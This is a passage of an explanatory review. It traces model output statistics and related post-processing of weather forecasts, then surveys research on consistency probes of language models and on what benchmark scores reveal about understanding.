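| 0 | 10°C | 7.3°C | 7.1°C | 5.0°C |

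At short range, nearly all of the gain comes from removing the bias. At longer range, more of it comes from pulling the forecast towards the average, the same damping that makes learned forecasts smooth. NOAA lists this adjustment for declining skill among the method's strengths.

The drawback is that MOS forecasts rare values less often than they occur. If temperatures in the example follow a bell curve, they exceed 20°C on 2.3% of days. The next-day equation forecasts such a temperature on 1.3% of days, and the equation for a correlation of 0.5 does so on about 0.003%. Each forecast value is still right on average. For example, the days on which MOS predicts 15°C average 15°C.

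### Forecasts that contradict one another

Glahn and Lowry fitted separate equations for the eastward and northward wind. Glahn had shown in 1970 that the wind speed calculated from these two forecasts was too low on average, and Rasp and colleagues later found the same bias in GraphCast. A third equation, for speed, corrected the bias, but the three forecasts no longer had to agree. For example, the component equations might give 3 and 4 m/s, which imply a speed of 5 m/s, while the speed equation gives 7 m/s.

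The first rain equations had a similar weakness. Dallavalle describes independent equations for the six hours before 18 UTC, the six hours after, and the whole twelve hours. They could give a 40% chance of rain in the first half and 35% for the full period, although the chance for the full period can't be lower than the chance for either half. A single equation could also produce a probability below zero or above 100%.

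Forecasts of temperature and dew point can be inconsistent in the same way. The dew point is the temperature at which the air becomes saturated, so it is normally no higher than the air temperature. On a foggy morning both might be 8°C. If the temperature equation gives a value one degree too low and the dew point equation gives one half a degree too high, the forecast is 7°C with a dew point of 8.5°C.

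Some contradictions disappear when every equation uses the same predictors. Least squares then preserves any relation that is a fixed weighted sum, so the probabilities of clear, scattered, broken and overcast skies add up to 100%. Wind speed isn't a weighted sum of the wind's components, so the forecast speed can still disagree with the forecast components. The forecast dew point can also still exceed the forecast temperature, because least squares doesn't enforce limits.

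This helps explain the mixed record of smooth learned forecasts. Geostrophic and hydrostatic balance are linear relations between fields, so if every possible outcome were exactly balanced, their average would be too, however blurred it was. A network trained towards the average can therefore do well on tests of balance and still get the wind speed wrong.

### The dispute over inflation

Users who wanted warnings of unusual weather disliked forecasts that stayed near the average. In the late 1950s, Klein and colleagues proposed "inflating" regression forecasts until they varied as much as the observations:

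$$\hat Y_{\text{inflated}}=\bar Y+\frac{\hat Y-\bar Y}{r}$$

Here *Ȳ* is the observed average. In the temperature example with a correlation of 0.5, inflation raises a forecast of 15°C to 20°C and makes forecasts above 20°C as common as observed temperatures above 20°C. But the RMSE rises from 4.3 to 5.0°C, and the temperature still averages 15°C on days when the inflated forecast is 20°C. With a single predictor, inflation undoes the shrinking and returns the raw model forecast minus its bias.

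Glahn and Roger Allen objected in 1966 that inflation reduces accuracy to increase variance. In 1999 the climate scientist Hans von Storch objected that the missing variance comes from things the predictors don't determine, so stretching the predictable part misrepresents that variance. He argued that adding random noise represents it more faithfully.

A single noisy forecast has an even higher RMSE, 6.1°C in the example, but many of them together form a calibrated ensemble. For a MOS forecast of 15°C, the ensemble would give about a 12% chance of a temperature above 20°C. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning needs that probability, and neither the shrunken forecast nor the inflated one provides it.

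Inflation is similar to retraining with an adjusted loss function, as Subich and colleagues did with GraphCast. Both restore the full strength of variations that minimizing squared error had suppressed, but retraining can do more than rescale the network's old output.

### Restoring the links between forecasts

Gneiting (2005) extended MOS to ensembles. The method, EMOS, uses the ensemble members *X*₁ to *X<sub>m</sub>* as predictors and gives a whole bell curve instead of one value:

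$$Y\sim\mathcal N\bigl(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\; c+d\,S^2\bigr)$$

*S*² is the variance of the members, so a wider ensemble gives a wider curve. The method corrects bias and spread for one variable at one place. It does not determine which temperatures in neighboring towns occur together, and a river model needs this kind of information for rainfall across a basin.

Ensemble copula coupling takes the dependence between towns from the raw ensemble. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities depend on one another, separate from the distribution of each. The forecaster draws corrected values for each town, then assigns them to the ensemble members in the same rank order as the raw forecasts. In the table below, the corrected values are 9, 11 and 13°C for town A, and 6, 8 and 11°C for town B.

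| Member | Raw, town A | Raw, town B | Corrected, town A | Corrected, town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

Member 2 was the warmest in both towns and still is. Random pairing could have made it the warmest in one town and the coldest in the other.

The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past observations instead. For a three-member ensemble, the forecaster picks three past dates and copies the ranking of the temperatures observed on them. The links therefore come from real weather, but in the basic version they don't depend on today's weather. Copula coupling takes today's weather into account but reproduces any false links in the numerical model.

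Both methods only reorder values, so the CRPS for each town stays the same. A benchmark that scores places one at a time would show no benefit from either method. The methods also don't enforce physical limits. Suppose the corrected temperatures are 7, 8 and 9°C and the corrected dew points are 7.5, 8 and 8.5°C. Even when the ranks match perfectly, the coldest member has a dew point above its temperature.

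### Are learned weather models a form of post-processing?

Bonavita suggests that learned weather models are nearly a form of statistical post-processing. On this view, Pangu-Weather is a forecast application rather than a general simulator of the atmosphere. It minimises average errors in chosen variables, which is also the aim of modern statistical post-processing. Bonavita adds that learned models have the advantage of starting from the analysis, so they don't have to wait for a numerical forecast to finish.

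This accurately describes the aim of models trained on squared or absolute error, and it predicts their faults well. Like MOS, learned models also depend on a stable source of data. Glahn and Lowry suspected that changes to the numerical model had biased their temperature and snow forecasts. ECMWF had to train AIFS further when it upgraded the IFS analysis.

Starting from the analysis saves time, but more importantly, it means Pangu-Weather has to predict the movement of a front itself, along with the wind, temperature and humidity around it. A MOS equation for day five gets the front's position that day from the numerical model.

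Forecasting directly from present conditions, which Glahn calls the classical method, is older than MOS. In 1905 Besson related rainfall in Paris to pressure and wind direction. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Travelers Research Center predicted cloud height and visibility at airports from current and recent observations. Glahn writes that beyond the first hour or two, this approach can't compete well with methods that account for the movement of weather systems. Learned weather models are classical in their inputs, but they do account for this movement, and they succeed at the longer lead times where the older equations failed.

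Post-processing corrects a finished forecast, whereas the early learned models produce a forecast without one. ECMWF's nudging experiments are the best evidence that this difference matters, because the learned forecast that improved the IFS had no finished IFS forecast to correct. Post-processing therefore describes what the early models were trained to achieve much better than it describes how they produce a forecast.

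### AIFS-TC: correcting a learned forecast

MOS has also been applied to learned forecasts. AIFS Single forecasts tropical cyclones that are far too weak, so the system in *AIFS-TC* corrects their peak wind and central pressure. It derives 112 quantities from predictors like those Glahn and Lowry used, including the forecast fields around the storm and the storm's recorded state at the start of the forecast. It replaces the linear equation with decision trees and small neural networks, and takes a weighted average of their outputs as the final correction.

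The training data covered storms from 2016 to 2024, and the test data covered 70 storms from 2025. The table gives the mean absolute error in peak wind, in knots, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. FNV3 is Google's cyclone model, and the official forecasts come from the US National Hurricane Center, which covers only two of the ocean basins.

| Cases | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | Official forecast |
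|---|---|---|---|---|
| All basins | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification, same two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The differences between the last three columns aren't statistically significant. The comparison slightly favours the two learned systems, because the human forecasters have to issue their forecast earlier.

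The correction reduced the average bias across all basins from −28.8 to −1.9 knots. Adding 29 knots to every forecast would also have nearly eliminated the average bias, but it would not have made the errors as small. The original bias was −10.9 knots in the North Indian Ocean and −39.7 knots in the North Atlantic, so a fixed addition would have left forecasts about 18 knots too strong in the first basin and 11 knots too weak in the second. The full correction still left a bias of −9.7 knots in the Southern Hemisphere.

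The bias was still −19.5 knots in cases of rapid intensification, although training gave these cases double weight. The official forecasts had almost the same bias, −19.7 knots. Part of the bias comes from the forecaster's dilemma, because the test selects storms that turned out to strengthen quickly.

Very little new meteorology went into the correction. A scientist stated the goal, the permitted data and the test in plain language, and the language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the rest in a few hours. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) present the modest scale as an advantage in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, because ECMWF can develop the correction separately from the global model. They plan to run it in real time and extend it to the ensemble.

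The old side effects are still possible. The wind and pressure corrections come from separately trained models, and *AIFS-TC* scores them separately, without testing whether a storm's corrected wind is consistent with its corrected pressure. The correction also changes only two numbers per storm at each forecast time, so the AIFS wind map still shows the weak cyclone, and the correction doesn't help a wave model that takes its winds from that map.

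### WeatherNext Cyclones: best-track values from the same network

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) describes a Google model that predicts storm intensity and global weather together. The model is based on FGN, a learned ensemble model. At every six-hour step, it outputs the usual weather fields and a set of cyclone maps. One map gives the probability that a storm's centre is close to each point. The others give the peak wind, central pressure and size that such a storm would have. A tracking program then extracts each storm's path and strength.

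The cyclone maps were trained on best-track records of nearly 5,000 storms. This gets around the weak winds in ERA5, because the network learns the recorded peak wind even where the gridded wind field can't represent it.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model gained more than 24 hours of lead time on average for track, intensity and wind structure. Its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that used to take about a decade. For weather fields, its CRPS was better than that of ECMWF's numerical ensemble on 99.2% of targets in 2023, by 10.8% on average.

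One of the reviewers pointed out that the storm comparison counts only cases in which every model predicts a storm, which favours a model that misses many storms but forecasts the rest well. But the same reviewer had independently tested the live forecasts and found them better than those of existing models for intensity and rapid intensification.

To find the source of the gains, Alet and colleagues compared versions of the model on the 2023 storms. Training on cyclone records hardly changed the intensity of storms in the ordinary weather fields and improved their tracks only marginally, from about day five. The clear gain in intensity came from reading the new cyclone maps instead of the weather fields. The researchers also applied a simple version of this idea to a rival model, GenCast. They estimated its peak winds from its central pressures, using a formula fitted to past storms, and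 both the errors and the bias fell significantly.

These results suggest that the network's weather fields already contained much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, and that only a statistical link to the recorded values was missing. MOS supplies the same kind of link. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question how the model can be so accurate with data at 28 km resolution.

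In the reviews published with *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the first referee objected to calling the model a new paradigm. The referee saw it as a global forecast model with a cyclone diagnosis attached, because the predicted cyclone values don't feed back into the weather fields. The researchers agreed that the values have no influence during a forecast. They defended joint training on the grounds that storm records are scarce and weather data abundant, and that what the network learns from one can help with the other. Their comparison supports this only weakly, since the benefit to tracks was small and late.

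The referee also noted that each step's cyclone values don't depend directly on the previous step's, so a storm's strength could jump from one step to the next. The researchers replied that frequent jumps would have caused many false alarms for rapid intensification, and they didn't see many false alarms. They couldn't rule out small inconsistencies.

The cyclone maps don't feed back into the weather forecast, so if they give a storm of 120 knots and the wind field shows one of 80, the next forecast step starts from the weaker storm. Anyone who takes the peak wind from one output and the surrounding winds from the other may be combining winds from two storms that don't match.

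## Consistency probes in language models

A consistency probe tests whether a system's answers fit together, rather than how many are correct. The weather counterpart tests whether forecast winds fit the forecast pressure. For language models, researchers usually compare answers to related questions.

### Finding a fault without the right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define such a test with two relations. If the questions *x*₁ to *x<sub>n</sub>* are related in a certain way (*P*), their true answers must also be related in a certain way (*Q*), so the answers of a model *f* should be too:

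$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\bigl(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one number is wrong. A tester can know this before the tournament starts, but can't tell which number is wrong.

| Type of probe | What the tester compares | Example of a failure |
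|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Answers to logically related questions | 60% for rain and 60% for no rain |
| Stability under rewording | Answers to one question in different words | "Yes" to one wording and "no" to another |
| Explaining and using | A definition and its application | A correct definition of a haiku, then a poem that isn't one |
| Saying and doing | A model's statements about its work or conduct, and the work or conduct itself | A model writes a rhyme and then denies that it rhymes |

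### Forecasts and decisions that contradict one another

These probes suit forecasts because the right answers don't exist yet. Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. They measured how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite were from adding up to 1, and called a gap above 0.2 a strong violation. They also reworded questions and asked about quantities that can only move one way, such as the 100-metre world record. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, under which the probability of *A* given *B*, times the probability of *B*, must equal the probability of *B* given *A*, times the probability of *A*.

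| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 contradicted itself far less on the simple checks but only a little less on Bayes' rule. Telling it to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its violations on the first check to 2.9%, but its violations under rewording rose to 17.3%.

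The same team asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse and compared the answers. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. Few lawyers would defend that pair of answers, even though they may disagree about whether to grant bail.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting test to ten checks and measured all of them in one unit, money. If a forecaster prices a $1 bet on an event at 50 cents and a $1 bet on its opposite at 60 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. In their version the prices move as the trader trades, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. For probabilities *p* and *q* of an event and its opposite, it is

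$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is 0.057, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. In the second case, the forecaster has in effect put the chance of the opposite at both 11% and 1%, a much worse disagreement than between 50% and 60%.

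On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of the checks on rewording. The threshold for failure was much stricter than the gap of 0.2 used in the earlier test, so these figures don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

### Explaining a concept, using it and judging the result

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model that defines a concept correctly can also apply it. Teachers usually assume this of students, for example that a student who can define a haiku can recognise one. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it passes the keystone but gets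 other questions about the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, a model had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write an example, or edit one. The potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification rate is double the actual error rate, so that guessing would score 1. The models got about 28% of the classification answers wrong, compared with 40% for writing and editing.

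When the researchers required several correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with the concept, its performance on further questions improved only modestly. This partly answers the objection that a definition alone is a poor test of understanding.

They then tested whether each model's judgments were consistent with its own output. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, and in a separate query judged whether the text was an example. The average incoherence was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is no better than guessing, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

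Although o3-mini was consistent about its own examples, it wasn't reliable in a related test, where it sometimes disagreed with its own answers. Each model started from exam questions it had answered correctly, wrote new questions on the same concepts, answered them, and graded the answers. The potemkin rate was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.46 for GPT-4o.

A broader test than asking a model to judge its own text would compare its description of what it would do in a situation with what it actually does. Chess engines allow a clean version of this test because they both evaluate positions and choose moves. If an engine has chosen well, its evaluation should hardly change after the move is played. Fluri and colleagues checked this in 400,000 positions for Leela Chess Zero, which is not a language model and plays better than any human. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluation changed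 by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of positions. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that reduced its own estimate to 0%. A system can therefore play far above human level and still make mistakes that an amateur can recognise.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

Researchers can test a model's consistency more precisely when they have complete knowledge of the world its training data describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. These models were small and had never seen ordinary text. They predicted the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. One was trained on shortest routes, another on slightly varied shortest routes,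 and the third, with 1.5 billion parameters, on random routes.

In all three, the turn with the highest predicted probability was legal nearly 100% of the time. That is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Choosing a column at random uses no information about the board, but it gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

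A stricter test compares two partial routes that have reached the same corner and have the same destination. The legal continuations are the same for both, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones for each. The network trained on shortest routes did so in 10% of cases, the one trained on varied routes in 5%, and the one trained on random routes in 50%.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-route network's trips. It had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could cause this, they added random errors at the same rate to trips from the true map. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's.

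Detours showed the practical effect of this inconsistency. When the researchers replaced 10% of turns with the network's lowest-ranked legal turn, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 6%. The random-route network still worked at that rate of detours, but it completed only 51% of trips when they replaced three-quarters of the turns.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models reached 53%.

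Later work has complicated the taxi result. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map in the internal values of the random-route network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from these values whether the taxi was there. When they changed the position represented in these values, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases.

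The network failed when its signal for the current corner on this map weakened and signals for other corners interfered. This happened on long trips that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. The network then chose turns that would have been legal at other corners. Strengthening the correct signal raised the score for matching continuations from 0.52 to 0.69.

This corrects the explanation for one network's contradictions, but the network still produces them. The correction doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest and varied routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with the same method. A consistency probe can detect that something is wrong, but here only inspecting the network's internal values could show whether it lacked a map or had a good one and used it badly.

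### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters only on simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions had an *R*² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999.

They then trained it further to output the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law makes this proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance *r*:

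$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. Someone who didn't know Newton's law could still have found the fault, because the same law should hold in every sample.

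The same paper includes a small test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions for each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but they are weak evidence about the models' knowledge of physics because the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing law partly to the design of the orbit model. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together. They gave their transformer continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions it could use.

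In a network given only two past positions, researchers could read the gravitational force from the internal values almost exactly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. In a network given 100, the *R*² for force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse could be read with an *R*² of about 0.998. The second network had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's explanation, and its predictions were more accurate. In this setting, choosing the model with the lower error would have meant choosing the one that represented force less well.

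### Results for models from 2026

Most of the language models in these studies are now old. More recent results suggest that contradictions have become rarer, especially in models that reason before answering, but that high accuracy still doesn't guarantee consistency.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 350 families, each containing a question and logical rewrites of it. For example, "if it rains, the match is off" becomes "if the match is on, it isn't raining". GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but differed widely in how often their answers agreed within a family.

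| Model | Families answered consistently |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% |

Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency arises because errors add up across questions. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 98.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only 94.6% of cases. This effect is too small to explain rates of 60.3% or 86.6%. The difference between the two GPT-5.4 models is even harder to explain this way, because they had the same accuracy on the same questions.

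Much of the remaining error and inconsistency came from questions with words such as "all" and "some". On questions without such words, GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 99.7% accuracy and 97.7% consistency. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so current systems may do better.

Results on rewording are mixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that 13 models often answered a factual or mathematical question correctly but failed on a rewording with the same meaning, or the reverse. But *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. With only ten pairs, any one model's true rate could differ from its measured rate by about 20 percentage points.

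In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones on two kinds of logical inference, in all three model families tested. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the larger models are worse reasoners, because the test measures how models distribute probability over related statements, and the larger ones may do better in other respects.

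The gap therefore seems to have narrowed on simple logical checks. The 2023 and 2026 studies used different questions and definitions of failure, so comparing their percentages doesn't show by how much.

### Objections to the probes

People contradict themselves too, so a contradiction alone doesn't separate a model from a person. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people misunderstand things in orderly ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than scores from people who took the same test. The weather studies have a better baseline, because researchers also calculated the balance errors of numerical models and of ERA5. Human inconsistency matters less when the question is whether to rely on a model's bail decisions, because it doesn't make those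 decisions any fairer.

Chance can also produce contradictions, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times to estimate this effect, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations under rewording. The 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers* were inconsistent even when the testers turned off random word choice. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues attributed only about 6% of the illegal turns to chance.

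A more serious worry for newer models is that the probes contain errors. Researchers often have a language model write the rewordings, and it can change the meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 machine-written rewordings and found that 13 contained different numbers from the original and six broke off mid-sentence. A rewording can also make a question easier by doing part of the reasoning, as when "the remaining 3" replaces "five pen pals and stopped writing to two". If a few per cent of the questions are faulty, they could account for most of the failures of a model that fails 2 or 3% of a test, but they can't explain a failure rate of 40%.

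A consistent system can still be wrong, as the weather map for 1 January 1995 would be if used as a forecast for 2020. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording. That forecaster would fail a check on conditional probabilities. If *A* has a 50% chance, and *B* has a 50% chance given *A*, then the chance of both should be 25%, but the forecaster would answer 50%.

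That check was also the best guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters tested, failures on it correlated at 0.92 with forecast error on questions from forecasting websites. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which may explain much of the positive correlation. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, they became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

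## From benchmark accuracy to understanding: the argument tested

A sceptic can argue that a high benchmark score alone is weak evidence of understanding, because a system can raise its score through behaviour that doesn't require understanding, and because developers optimise the system for that score or for something close to it. Both premises are true of learned weather models, which can, for example, lower their RMSE by smoothing their forecasts. But the conclusion follows only for some of the properties that people call understanding.

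### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Let *U* mean that a system has the property of interest, and *S* that it reaches a high score. Bayes' rule gives the odds on the property after the test:

$$\frac{P(U\mid S)}{P(\text{not }U\mid S)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(S\mid U)}{P(S\mid \text{not }U)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that before the test we give the system a 50% chance of having the property, and that 90% of systems with the property would reach the score. If 60% of systems without it would also reach the score, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability of the property rises only to 60%. If 10% would, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%.

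A shortcut increases the share of systems that succeed without the property, and optimisation increases it further. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards any relation that improves predictions, whether it is a physical mechanism or a statistical shortcut. But the strength of the evidence also depends on how far the shortcut can raise the score. If it adds only a few per cent, a very high score is still good evidence of the property.

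The ratio can be below 1. Suppose 20% of models with realistic fine detail reach a top score for ten-day RMSE, compared with 60% of smooth models. A top score then lowers the probability of realistic detail from 50% to 25%. Long-range forecasts may be close to this case. In the WP-MIP comparison, the Chinese model had the lowest temperature errors after day seven and lost wind energy over the widest range of scales.

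### What smoothing can't explain

A fully smoothed forecast is just the average weather for the time of year. In the first WeatherBench, such a forecast had a five-day RMSE of 816 m²/s² for Z500, while Pangu-Weather's developers reported 297 for their model. The two tests used different years and grids, but those differences can't explain a gap this large. A model must predict where this week's highs and lows will go to reduce the error that much.

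The score is therefore strong evidence of a model's ability to predict the movement of large weather patterns, but weak evidence of its ability to produce realistic rising air, because the winds that make air rise hardly affect the score.

A model may also have learned a property that its output doesn't show. A forecaster who thinks 8°C and 12°C are equally likely, and whose single forecast is scored by squared error, should answer 10°C even if they think 10°C is unlikely. This effect of scoring seems to explain most smoothing, since Subich and colleagues restored most of GraphCast's missing detail by training it further with a different loss function. The UK Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes a similar result for its learned model, FastNet. Changes to FastNet's training improved how it represents high-impact weather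 without making it less accurate. But retraining changes a network, so it may have learned some of the detail at that stage.

The missing butterfly effect has a different explanation. In experiments with a simple mathematical system, Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced it to training data that lacked small, fast motions, so here the fault is in what the networks learned. Benchmark scores don't distinguish this kind of fault from smoothing.

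An error in conservation doesn't show that a model has no physical basis, since HRES also loses water vapour and its developers built it from physical equations. Developers of numerical models also leave out some physics deliberately. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the example of sound waves, which many models exclude because they take a lot of computation to simulate and have little influence on the weather. They add that the comparison with learned models is imperfect, because the small, fast motions missing from the training data matter a great deal.

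### Published views on what the models learn

Bonavita sees Pangu-Weather as a forecast application rather than a simulator, and isn't surprised that it loses converging winds, because the model learns only relations that are predictable enough to reduce the error. Bonavita still considers the forecasts useful to people who depend mainly on large weather patterns and don't need all the fields to be physically consistent with one another.

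In *Machine learning and physics in weather forecasting*, Alan Thorpe and Florian Pappenberger disagree about how much physical consistency matters. Thorpe, a former head of ECMWF, thinks a trustworthy forecast has to obey the laws of physics. He worries that learned models mimic the weather without discovering the principles behind it, and he wants measures of consistency because RMSE and CRPS can mislead. Pappenberger, ECMWF's deputy director-general at the time, replies that many users may not notice or care whether forecasts are physically consistent. He also thinks developers can achieve both skill and consistency with suitable training.

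Thorpe and Pappenberger are partly answering different questions. Pappenberger is right that a forecast can be useful without being fully consistent, as the temperature forecasts for single towns show. That doesn't answer Thorpe's question about mimicry, which matters most when the weather differs from anything in the training data. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, who also work at ECMWF, share Thorpe's concern about scores. In *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (2026), they write that RMSE gives limited insight into whether a model reproduces the structures that produce severe weather.

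Thorpe also doubted that the record of past weather contains enough information for accurate forecasts, because the atmosphere can vary in so many ways and observations are sparse. Later results show that it does for large patterns up to about ten days ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues discuss an older estimate that forecasting from data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a nearly identical state and copy what followed. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes and can apply what it learned in one region to another. The training data also leave out many of the small motions that make errors grow quickly. Thorpe's doubt remains reasonable for small-scale weather, because the data contain much less information about it.

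Other researchers think the models may have learned physics in an unfamiliar form. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest that the networks solve physical equations that differ from the usual ones. They propose that the network's internal values at each mesh point act like the position of a particle in a space with many dimensions, and that each stage of calculation moves these particles towards a state that minimises a learned quantity. The researchers compare this quantity to free energy in physics.

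They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that different models represent the atmosphere in similar ways and their forecast skill is correlated. The second is that GraphCast and Aurora adjust large weather patterns early in their calculations and smaller ones later, as one would expect if the proposal were right. Beylich and colleagues found the same order in a third model, ArchesWeather. But two networks trained on ERA5 could resemble each other because they share their data, and their skill could be correlated because some days are easier to forecast than others. The proposal is interesting, but this evidence doesn't yet favour it over simpler hypotheses.

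Chalumeau and colleagues take a middle position on tropical cyclones, arguing that better scores near cyclones show forecast skill but don't identify the mechanisms a model has learned. They are more hopeful that learned models can capture physical relations beyond ordinary weather, a conclusion they base on other evidence, including the realistic link between wind and pressure in the forecast storms.

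### Learning the weather like a video

Suppose someone plays ERA5's record of one September backwards. Each frame is still a realistic state of the atmosphere, with winds that fit the pressure, and the total amount of dry air hardly changes. A model that produced this sequence would pass every test that checks one frame at a time, even though its midlatitude storms would travel mostly from east to west and its hurricanes would strengthen over land.

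Lassen and colleagues make the same point mathematically. Let *F* be the true rule by which the atmosphere changes, and let each *Q<sub>j</sub>* measure how far a rule violates one physical law. The set of rules that pass every test in a collection *J*, and the greatest distance between any of them and the true rule, are

$$\mathfrak F_J=\{\tilde F:\;Q_j[\tilde F]=0\ \text{for all } j\in J\},\qquad R_J=\sup_{\tilde F\in\mathfrak F_J}\|\tilde F-F\|$$

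Adding a test can remove wrong rules but never add them, so *R<sub>J</sub>* can't increase. But it need not become small unless the tests together rule out every wrong rule. *R<sub>J</sub>* describes the worst case, and a network trained on decades of real weather is unlikely to have learned the most misleading rule that passes, so consistency tests can be more informative in practice than the formula suggests.

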